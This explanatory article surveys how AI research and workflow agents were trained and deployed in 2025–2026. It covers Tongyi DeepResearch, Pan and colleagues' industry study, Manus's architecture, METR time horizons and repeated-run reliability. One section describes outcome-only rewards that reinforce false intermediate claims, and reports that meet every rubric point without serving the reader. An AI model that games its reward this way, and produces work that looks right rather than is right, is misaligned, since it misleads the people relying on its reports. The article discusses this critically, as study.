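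Before reinforcement learning began, the team removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly. During training, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. As the model improved, software replaced the questions it had mastered with harder ones. The team also left some failed attempts out of the updates, such as those that hit the length limit before giving an answer, because training on all the failures could make the model collapse. Finally, the team averaged the parameters of several variants of the model.

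A model adapts closely to the conditions of its training, as one experiment shows. Researchers trained versions of a model with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens on questions chosen to suit the largest limit. The 64,000-token version wrote increasingly long attempts and earned the highest rewards. The 32,000-token version learned to write shorter ones, presumably because long attempts ran out of space and earned nothing.

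The scores below are percentages from the Tongyi DeepResearch team's September 2025 comparison. BrowseComp is a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 in a ReAct loop | 29.8 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| OpenAI o3 in a ReAct loop | 24.9 | 49.7 | not given |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 26.6 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
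| Tongyi DeepResearch | 32.9 | 43.4 | 70.9 |

This is a strong result for such a small model, but the table doesn't settle which system was better. The developers tested their own model, and on Humanity's Last Exam they used only the 2,154 questions without images, whereas OpenAI's 26.6% is for the full test. On BrowseComp, Deep Research was clearly ahead of the smaller model but barely ahead of o3, a general model in a simple loop, which fits Fulford's remark about the shared training data.

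The model was also inconsistent on individual questions. It averaged 43.4% on BrowseComp over three runs but answered 59.6% of the questions correctly at least once, so it got many right in one run and wrong in another. The team's "Heavy Mode" takes advantage of this by running several agents on the same question and combining their reports with another model call, which raised the score to 58.3%. Heavy Mode puts a fixed workflow around the trained agents, in which code runs the research step before the synthesis step.

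Some of the newest open work focuses on mid-training. *MidTool* (2026), from August, provides open mid-training data for tool use and argues that the agentic skill of leading models doesn't come only from later training stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), from October, does something similar for programming agents. Mid-training improved two Nemotron models in every scaffold tested. Records of agents at work were essential to this improvement, since ordinary software-engineering data alone gave much smaller gains after fine-tuning. Each comparison used a single run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

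Reinforcement learning was still difficult. It took too much computing power on the larger Nemotron model, and on the smaller one it was hard to get clear gains over a well-tuned starting point. Open projects in 2026 can start with much better data than those of early 2025, but some still cannot carry out reinforcement learning, the last stage of training.

### Why few firms could do this in 2025

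Small versions of this training were not rare. Sang and colleagues list 14 research agents from March to September 2025 that learned their search strategy in training, and mark ten as academic work. Six of the academic agents learned from fixed, offline collections, typically Wikipedia. The other four trained online, as did all four industry agents. One of the industry agents, *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), reached 28.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. So a university could train an agent to answer factual questions from an encyclopedia, but building a product that writes long reports from the open web was a much larger undertaking.

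Suitable data was one obstacle, because the web has few research-level questions with known answers and even fewer records of someone working through them, and writing either by hand is slow. The Tongyi DeepResearch team generated its questions with software that collected linked facts from the web, combined some of them into a question, and then made the question vaguer to increase its difficulty. That is presumably why the regiment question reads like a riddle. At OpenAI, Tobin called high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys to success".

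Training a model on the live web was also difficult because it took so many page loads. For example, if a model makes 16 attempts at one task and opens 100 pages in each, the task takes 1,600 page loads. A single pass through 10,000 such tasks would need 16 million, and websites often limit or block automated visitors. Paid search services also charge for each query.

Live websites make the training less reliable as well as more expensive. If a search service fails halfway through an attempt, the model may earn a zero for a sound plan, and the developers can't easily tell whether the model or the tool caused the failure. The Tongyi team put a layer of software between the model and its tools that stored earlier results, retried failed calls and switched to a backup search service when necessary. Models that learn to operate a screen have the same problem, because a pop-up or a new layout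 can change the task between attempts.

A simulation avoids most of this. The Tongyi team built an offline environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia for quick experiments, and rewards there rose much as they did on the real web. Another system in Sang and colleagues' survey, ZeroSearch, replaces the search engine with a language model that produces both relevant and useless documents. Simulations are cheap and repeatable, but a model trained only on them may do worse with current information and messy websites. The Tongyi team did its final training with real tools.

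Finally, the developer needs a reward, which limits the tasks that are suitable. Code can check the name of a regiment against the right answer, or run a program's tests. A market analysis has no single right answer. OpenAI's rubrics extend the method to such work, but someone has to produce a rubric for each task, and the grading model has to apply it correctly.

### What the reward does not check

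Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes can reinforce false claims. Suppose that in one attempt at the regiment question, the model never checks the dates and concludes that the officer was Kearny. Kearny had commanded the same regiment before Mason, so the model still answers the 12th Cavalry and receives a reward of 1. The update then makes the whole attempt more likely, including the false statement about Kearny and the failure to check the dates. Some developers add process rewards, which score the intermediate steps, but these require a way to judge each step.

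Noisy web sources make this worse. If an attempt takes a claim from an unreliable page and the claim happens to be right, it can earn the same reward as careful research when only the answer is scored. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Deep Research might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. OpenAI also reported that Deep Research invented fewer facts than its existing ChatGPT models, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably make a model less truthful. OpenAI's team also checked citations during training, a check that an answer-only reward doesn't include.

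Open-ended work is hard to score even with a careful grader. According to Sang and colleagues, people judge research by qualities such as insight and critical analysis, which no reward yet measures reliably. A rubric can check whether a market report covers the main competitors and cites its figures, but a report could meet every point and earn the full reward in training while missing the one development that matters to the reader. Tongyi DeepResearch's main scores come from questions with short answers, although its developers intend it to write in-depth reports. They say the faithfulness of those reports still needs to improve.

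## How the agents deployed in 2025 were built, and why

Few companies in 2025 could train a model on whole tasks, but any company could put an off-the-shelf model in an agent loop and let it choose its own steps. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose instead to fix the order of the steps in advance, as the developers of the insurance workflow C01 did. They accepted a less capable system in return for a more controllable one. But most of these teams were automating a particular business process. The evidence on general agents, which are products meant for open-ended tasks in many domains, suggests that their developers did let the model choose its own steps.

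### Who took part in the study

Pan and colleagues come from three American universities, IBM Research and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They collected their data between April and November 2025 and published the study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers found their 20 interview cases by snowball sampling. They started with AI teams at large technology companies in their professional network and let each round of interviews guide the search for the next. Later rounds added other industries and smaller firms, though 15 of the 20 organisations were still mature or late-stage businesses. Fourteen of the systems were in full production and six were in pilot use.

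For the survey, Pan and colleagues circulated 47 questions through events for agent developers, an online course and social media. They received 306 valid responses, but their main results use only the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies widely by question. Of these 86 respondents, 60 said how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, but only 22 said how many models it uses.

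Neither sample can show how common a design was across the industry. Company policy determined which teams could give interviews, most of those teams worked in the Americas, and the survey probably reached people close to the researchers. Pan and colleagues therefore offer their results as qualitative evidence rather than "fixed prevalence estimates". Even if the 20 cases had been a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

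### What the teams had built

| Finding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fixed the sequence of tasks | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The system explored without constraint | 1 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team used models off the shelf, with no further training | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team wrote its own scaffold instead of using a framework | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| The system ran at most about 10 steps before a person intervened | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
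| The system ran fewer than 5 steps before a person intervened | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |

Not all of the 16 "structured workflows" were strict scripts. In C01, small agent loops complete each of the three fixed steps. Nine of the 20 teams had built systems that look up documents as they work. These ranged from a single agent that retrieves material through tool calls to pipelines with more than 20 subtasks, where developers specified the retrieval for each one. The team behind C12, which optimises database queries, had written its own ReAct loop, in which the model chooses every tool call. The outer layer of most of these systems can fairly be described as a hard-coded flowchart, but that description often doesn't fit what happens inside it.

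The one system that explored freely, C09, moves programs to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing tool. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems, and automated tests check its changes before they go any further. The remaining three cases presumably had more freedom to plan than the 16, but within some limit.

The 68% figure measures autonomy, not whether code or a model picks the steps. It includes an agent that chooses eight actions by itself and then waits for approval, but excludes a fixed pipeline of 20 subtasks that runs overnight. Pan and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that teams use "static workflows", but the survey shows only that most systems ran for a short time between human interventions. The evidence for static workflows comes from the interviews.

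Training is separate from what controls the steps, so the off-the-shelf figure doesn't measure control either. Of the six teams that used further training, five fine-tuned on examples and one, C06 in biomedical research, used a model trained by reinforcement learning.

Most agents also handled a narrow range of tasks. Pan and colleagues' list includes agents for customer care, human resources, chemical data, code completion and diagnosing website outages. A couple are broader, such as an assistant for cloud engineers, but most handle a process that the company already carried out in some form. Developers can script such a process because they already know its steps, but they can't script a product that has to plan a holiday for one user and analyse share prices for the next.

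### Why they chose control

Teams fixed the sequence of steps mainly for reliability. A model that plans for itself may handle the same request differently each time, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and its mistakes hard to trace. Many teams also had an existing procedure to copy. If nurses have always looked up a patient's coverage before reviewing medical necessity, a developer can keep that order and have the model do the individual steps. Teams especially restricted systems that dealt with outside customers, fixing their sequences of actions and limiting retrieval to chosen document stores, because an error there could lose the company money or trust.

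Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct results, so they couldn't easily tell whether giving the model more freedom made the system better or worse. They relied on user trials and monitoring instead. Regulated industries have little public data, and the teams behind C01 and C16 spent months collecting and labelling their own. For C04, an automated communication service, each client has its own tools and local way of speaking, so a benchmark for one client would not suit the next.

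Errors also came to light slowly. An insurer's reply, for example, can take weeks. Programming is an exception, because compiling a program and running its tests gives an immediate and fairly objective check on the work. This let the teams behind C09 and C12 improve their systems quickly, and it probably helps explain why the only unconstrained system in the study was in programming.

Most teams filled the gap with expert review. Among 31 surveyed systems, 74% relied on people to check results, and 52% used another model as a judge, often alongside human review. C10, which assists software teams, recommends an action and an engineer carries it out. Reliance on human review explains why runs were short better than it explains why their steps were fixed in advance. A reviewer can follow eight steps more easily than eighty, whether a developer or the model chose them, and can check a finished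 insurance request without knowing the order of the tool calls.

Five teams reported that older company software, with its security and compliance requirements, had limited what their agents could do or where they could use them. Six teams gave their systems read-only access. C16, for example, diagnoses outages and files a report, but engineers make the repair. Its developers also put a layer of simplified tools between the model and the live system. These measures restrict which actions are possible, but a model with read-only tools can still choose freely among those tools.

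Model upgrades cause problems for both fine-tuned models and elaborate scripts. Teams said they preferred writing prompts because a fine-tuned model needs costly retraining whenever its base model changes. But prompts and scaffolds also become adapted to one model's behavior, and a newer model can break them even if it is more capable. The more carefully tuned prompts a workflow has, the more places an upgrade can break it. Because of such breakage, the C10 team had to keep old models running alongside new ones.

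Speed and cost were not major concerns for most teams. Among 53 surveyed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no need for real-time answers. Voice systems were the main exception, since callers notice a pause. Teams said the cost of running a model was negligible next to the salaries of the doctors and engineers whose time it saved. Most of them could have afforded the extra model calls of an autonomous agent, so the predictable costs of a workflow were probably a secondary benefit.

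These reasons come from the builders, and the study can't show that scripting made their systems succeed. For these findings, Pan and colleagues looked only at systems that had reached a pilot or production, so teams that scripted their agents and failed anyway would not appear. The full survey, which includes prototypes and research projects, shows more systems that run for tens of steps or have no explicit limit. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams experiment with autonomy and then reduce it for deployment. They may well be right, but the survey compares different systems at one point in time, and the results would look much the same if the ambitious prototypes had never been released. Tests of both designs on the same tasks are better evidence of which is more reliable.

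### General agents in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues looked at a different part of the market. They kept 30 of 95 candidate products, choosing those that were publicly available by the end of 2025, suitable for general tasks and usable without programming skills. They sorted these products by how people use them.

| Category | Products | Examples | What probably picks the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
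| Chat products with tools | 12 | Manus, ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code | The model, in most modes |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, ByteDance's Agent TARS | The model, by clicking, typing and navigating |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow's agents | A sequence the customer sets up, with model decisions inside some blocks |

The last column is inferred from Staufer and colleagues' descriptions, because their categories describe interfaces and not control. The clearest case is the enterprise platforms, which are typically workflow builders with "agentic actions within nodes". Eight of the 13 have a visual canvas, including those from Salesforce, Zapier and Google. HubSpot's Breeze has customers fill in the fields of a prompt template and choose what triggers a run. These platforms also tend to offer narrower actions, such as updating a record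 in a customer database. Command-line products like Claude Code can edit files and run commands, which lets a model do almost anything the computer can.

If all 13 enterprise platforms count as workflows and none of the other 17 products do, workflows make up 43% of the Index. They would be a majority only if at least three of the chat or browser products were also scripted. That is possible, since early versions of Google's Deep Research ran on an engineered pipeline behind an ordinary chat window, and 23 of the 30 products are closed source, so outsiders can't inspect their code. Still, the Index gives little support to the claim that hard-coded flowcharts dominated general agents in 2025. It supports the narrower claim that workflow builders dominated the products sold to businesses for automating their own processes.

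The Index's selection rules also make it a weaker test of that claim. To be included, a product had to choose its own tools and make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. A prompt chain sold as an agent would fail both requirements, so the Index can't show how many such products were on the market. For the platforms, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. What customers actually built may have been much simpler.

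### The dispute over Manus

Manus, a general agent launched in March 2025, works on its own virtual computer with a web browser, a command line and a file system. The French AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais tested it that month and classed it as a workflow. If he was right, one of the year's best-known general agents was a scripted workflow, which would be strong evidence against the reading of the Index given above.

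Early reports gave conflicting impressions of how Manus was built. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), a user obtained code from Manus's virtual computer by asking Manus for it. The code indicated that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a browser. Yichao "Peak" Ji, who co-founded Manus and leads its research, confirmed the basic architecture and said it used several agents. The list of tools suggests that the model chose which ones to use, but a script could also have called them.

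The 2025 paper *From Mind to Machine* describes three agents. A planner splits the task into steps, an executor carries them out with tools, and a verifier checks the results. This description isn't enough to tell whether the system is a workflow or an autonomous agent. It would be a workflow if code always called the three in that order, and an agent if the executor could ask for a new plan and decide when to stop.

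An agent's checklist is a script only if it was written into the code in advance and the code enforces it. If the model writes the list after reading the request and can rewrite it partway through, the model is still in control. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes how Manus, when given a task, displays a summary of the steps it plans to take, then a log of every action and a checklist of its progress. A user could easily take this display for a script.

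The most direct evidence comes from the company's own account. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes a loop in which the model picks each action until the task is complete, which takes about 50 tool calls on average. This makes the system an agent by Anthropic's definition. In complex tasks, the model keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it works. Rewriting the list repeats the goal at the end of a very long prompt, where the model is less likely to lose track of it. Failed actions also stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating them.

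Code does restrict the model's choices. Manus has what programmers call a state machine, a set of rules about which actions are available in which situation. After a new message from the user, for instance, the model has to reply before it does anything else. The scaffold enforces such rules by masking, which sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero while the model is writing. Treating each action as a single choice, the probability of an allowed action *a* becomes

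P′(a) = P(a) / (sum of P over all allowed actions)

Suppose the model gives a browser action a probability of 0.5, a shell command 0.3 and a message to the user 0.2. If the rules forbid messages at that point, the probabilities become 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the browser and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the shell, and the model still chooses between them. If the rules allowed only the browser action, its probability would be 1, and the code would determine the action. A state machine that allowed only one action in every state would be a pure workflow, so workflows and agents lie on a continuum. Manus seems to be well towards the agent end, because its rules typically permit a whole group of tools, such as all the browser tools.

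Ji masked tools instead of removing them partly to save money. Manus reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes, and most of what it reads at each step repeats the previous step. Model providers store this repeated text and charge less for it. With Claude Sonnet, a million stored tokens cost $0.30, compared with $3 for new ones. The tool descriptions sit near the start of the prompt, so changing them partway through a task means paying full price again for everything after them.

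Manus had changed the design by October 2025. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji said that in March or April, updating the to-do list had taken up perhaps a third of all actions in some tasks. A separate planning agent had since taken over the list, and the main agent called it like any other tool. Another subagent handled complex searches, and Ji described it as "more like a workflow" with a fixed output format. Manus had a general executor and very few other agents, because Ji considered communication between agents difficult and saw no reason to copy the job titles of a human company.

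These accounts support classing Manus as an agent that contains some workflows. But they come from an interested party, and the detailed ones date from July and October, after the company had rebuilt the system several times. The March version that Langlais tested may have been more rigid. Ji's remark about the to-do list is evidence against a strict script even then, since a fixed sequence would not need a model to keep revising its plan. Outside tests are also weak evidence of which design a system uses, because an agent that plans badly or gives up at the first obstacle can look just like a script with a missing branch.

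Langlais's objection would be stronger if it were about Manus's training. The company did not train its own model on whole tasks, so Manus was not a model-native agent as Sang and colleagues use the term. Ji says this was deliberate. At a previous startup, he had trained models from scratch, and each round of training and testing took one or two weeks. GPT-3 then made those models obsolete. By changing prompts and scaffolding instead of training a model, Manus could release improvements within hours.

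He also had a technical objection to reinforcement learning. It works best with a fixed set of actions, and Manus no longer had one after the arrival of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users connect their own tools. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of their 30 products, so other companies that considered training their own model would have faced the same problem.

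Ji's reasons for not training resemble those of Pan and colleagues' interviewees, but he drew the opposite conclusion about structure. His team regularly runs the same scaffold with a weaker and a stronger model. If the stronger model does much better, they take it as a sign that the scaffold will benefit from future models too. He said the biggest improvements since launch had come from removing parts of the scaffold and "trusting the model a little more". The C10 team, by contrast, found that a new model could break the system they had built.

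Different circumstances probably explain much of this. A Manus user is often watching, can take over the virtual computer at any time, and rates the result from one to five stars, so the company quickly finds out whether a change helped. The company also can't predict users' requests well enough to script the steps in advance. An insurance team knows the procedure in advance but may wait weeks to learn about a mistake.

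### Adoption and architecture after 2025

The statistics often quoted in this debate measure how many companies use agents, not what share of those agents are scripted workflows. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with AI agents. A company that had connected three blocks in a workflow builder and one that had given a model free use of a computer could both have answered yes. Adoption and the share of workflows could therefore change independently.

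Counting workflows on a single platform has a similar limitation. The 2026 study of 6,003 n8n workflows showed how people build on n8n, but a sample of only workflows can't show what proportion of all deployed systems are workflows. To find out whether that proportion has changed, researchers would have to ask a comparable group of teams what chooses the next step in their systems. Pan and colleagues have begun to audit deployed systems directly, which would also avoid relying on developers' descriptions of their own work.

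Pan and colleagues' data end in November 2025 and describe systems built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. Three of the 20 teams were already planning to use reinforcement learning for complex work across several systems. Better models weaken the argument that an agent will plan badly, and Manus's experience suggests that some developers respond by removing structure. But a better model doesn't make an insurer answer sooner, supply a missing benchmark or modernise a hospital's software. Pan and colleagues also expect some systems to keep human oversight as a deliberate design choice. The share of scripted systems may therefore have fallen fastest in programming, where checks are quick, and much less in fields like insurance. The figure of 16 out of 20 is not a reliable description of the industry in late 2026.

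## How errors add up over steps and over repeated runs

A system that gets nearly every step right can still fail most long tasks, because a single wrong step may spoil the result. Similarly, an agent that usually completes a task may rarely complete it ten times in a row. A simple formula describes both effects, but real agents partly violate its assumptions.

### Multiplying over steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what came before, and nothing repairs an error. The run succeeds only if every step does, so

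P(run succeeds) = p^n

If *p*, the success rate on each step, is 0.95, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 60% of the time and a run of 20 steps about 36%. To get 20 steps right in 99% of runs, the system would need a success rate of 99.95% on each step.

Now add a check after each step that catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one retry. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, be caught and succeed on the retry:

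0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988

| Steps | Run succeeds without checks | Run succeeds with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 79% |
| 50 | 8% | 55% |

This is why short runs with checks appeal to builders. That fits the survey by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of systems ran at most about 10 steps before a person intervened.

Most of the remaining failures come from errors the check misses, which affect 1% of steps. Failed retries affect only 0.2%. Adding a second retry would raise the 20-step success rate only to 81%, while a check that caught 95% of errors would raise it to 91%. A developer with limited time should probably spend it improving the check.

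### Repairs and repeated mistakes

The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they notice their own mistakes. A programming agent that writes a faulty line can run the program, read the error message and fix the line a step later. That run would count as a failure under the formula, even though the mistake only delayed it.

Newer models adapt better after mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by a later model. The later model was much more likely to change its approach instead of repeating the action that had failed. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. An agent that sends an insurance request to the wrong company gets no such feedback, so the formula probably describes insurance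 requests better than programming.

The formula is too optimistic about retries, because errors are not independent. A model that misreads an insurer's criterion once may well misread it again. In the extreme case that every retry repeats the original error, the checked workflow's success rate over 20 steps would fall back to 36%. The check would still be useful, because about half of all runs would stop and go to a person instead of continuing with an error.

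METR gives each task to the same agent several times, and the outcomes tend to repeat. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been unanimous.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and sometimes a single step determines whether the whole task succeeds. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies a version of the formula to a collection of math puzzles, replacing the number of steps with the time a person needs. It treats the formula only as a baseline, because solving these puzzles often depends on finding one correct simplification rather than on completing a long derivation without errors.

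### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. It times contractors on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and starts six runs of an agent on each task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

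The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human time. This is the p^n formula with minutes instead of steps. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon follows from setting S(t) to 0.8:

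t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322h

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to the 15 minutes METR measured. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fits much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so Ord's model predicts 93 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a measured value of 27 minutes.

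Noise in the human times probably accounts for part of this gap. METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026) explains that this noise tends to push 80% horizons down, and to push 50% horizons up for the most capable models. As a very rough correction, it suggests raising 80% horizons by 20% and lowering those models' 50% horizons by 30%. With these corrections, Opus 4.5 has a measured 80% horizon of 32 minutes and a predicted one of 65, so the prediction is still too high by a factor of two.

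How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. If success rates barely change across that range, a small change in a model's results could move its 80% horizon by many minutes.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the proposal, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

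S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the timescale, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes as a task gets longer. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. With a *k* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which would be 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, still above the measured 27 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained the discrepancy, and was puzzled that its *k* was not unusually low.

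The choice of curve matters most for work that demands high reliability. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes if the failure rate is constant, but only about 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

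### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as Hamilton's, even if an agent is as likely to fail in the second hour of a task as it was in the first. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and that half of all tasks are easy. If the failure rate is constant within each task, it completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones. The average falls from 50% at one hour to 41% at two hours. A single constant failure rate would give 25% at two hours, so the overall rate appears to decline even though it is constant in both groups.

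Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that the usual horizon curves cannot rule it out, but repeated runs can help. In the example above, two separate runs of the same one-hour task both succeed with an average probability of (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. If the failure rate fell during a task, the single two-hour run would succeed more often than the pair.

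Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models on the original set of tasks, the evidence suggested a rising rate. On the newer set, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which researchers can't confirm from the data. Even if the rate does rise, errors could be compounding within a run, or difficulty could be growing faster than human time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

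### Horizons in late 2026

Time horizons have grown considerably since these disputes began. METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. It then added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's announcement of the newer task set, Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. A strong model therefore fails few tasks, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

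METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

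A company also can't directly apply a horizon measured on METR's tasks to its own process. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026) reports broadly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating software visually. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours the job takes.

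The writer Ramez Naam takes the criticism further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts with data on OpenAI's internal use of its models. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on this real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam argues that this is because automatically scored tests favour tidy tasks. But real work differs from METR's tests in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from errors accumulating over longer tasks.

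### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao et al., 2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed. In each run, the agent uses tools and talks to a simulated user with a hidden goal. The grader then compares the final state of a database with the correct state.

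Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, give the estimator. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10 = 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average when the rate comes from so few runs.

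The more familiar pass@k is the probability of succeeding at least once in *k* tries:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In the same example, pass@2 is 1 because any two of the five runs include at least one success. As *k* rises, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests of agents that operate a screen, the agents succeeded at least once in ten runs about twice as often as they succeeded in all ten.

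Average success rates don't show this difference. Imagine two sets of ten tasks, with an agent that averages 70% on both. In set A, it always completes seven tasks and never completes the other three. In set B, it has a 70% chance of completing each task on every run.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| All three runs succeed (pass^3) | 70% | 34% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 70% | 17% |
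| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 70% | 99.8% |

Set A is better for a process that has to run unsupervised, because the developer can identify the three impossible tasks and send them to a person. Set B is better if the system can reliably check whether a result is correct, as it sometimes can by running a program's tests, because it can then retry until it succeeds. In set A, retrying the impossible tasks wastes money because they will fail again.

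Real agents fall between the two. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding assistants published in July, found more variation. The researchers built 16 scenarios from interviews with programmers and records of how people used the team's own product. They ran each scenario with a neutral simulated user and with an irritable one, for a total of 32 scenario points. They then repeated the whole set five times with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was unsteady enough to expose variation. Automatic checks, such as running the project's tests, determined whether each run passed.

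| Passes in five runs | Scenario points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Fifteen points passed on every run, one failed on every run, and 16 varied. The average pass rate was 72.5%, but pass^5 was only 47%, and 97% of the points passed at least once. If every point had the same 72.5% chance of passing on each run, pass^5 would have been about 20%. The agent was therefore more consistent than in set B, but much less consistent than in set A.

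The overall score barely reflected this variation. AgentLens combines the automatic checks with another model's ratings into a quality index from 0 to 100. The index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 across the five runs because gains on some scenarios cancelled out losses on others. The agent would have looked very stable from the index alone, even though a programmer who repeated the same request could have seen it fail.

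Five passes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time, so some tasks in the 15 points that "always passed" would probably fail if run more times.

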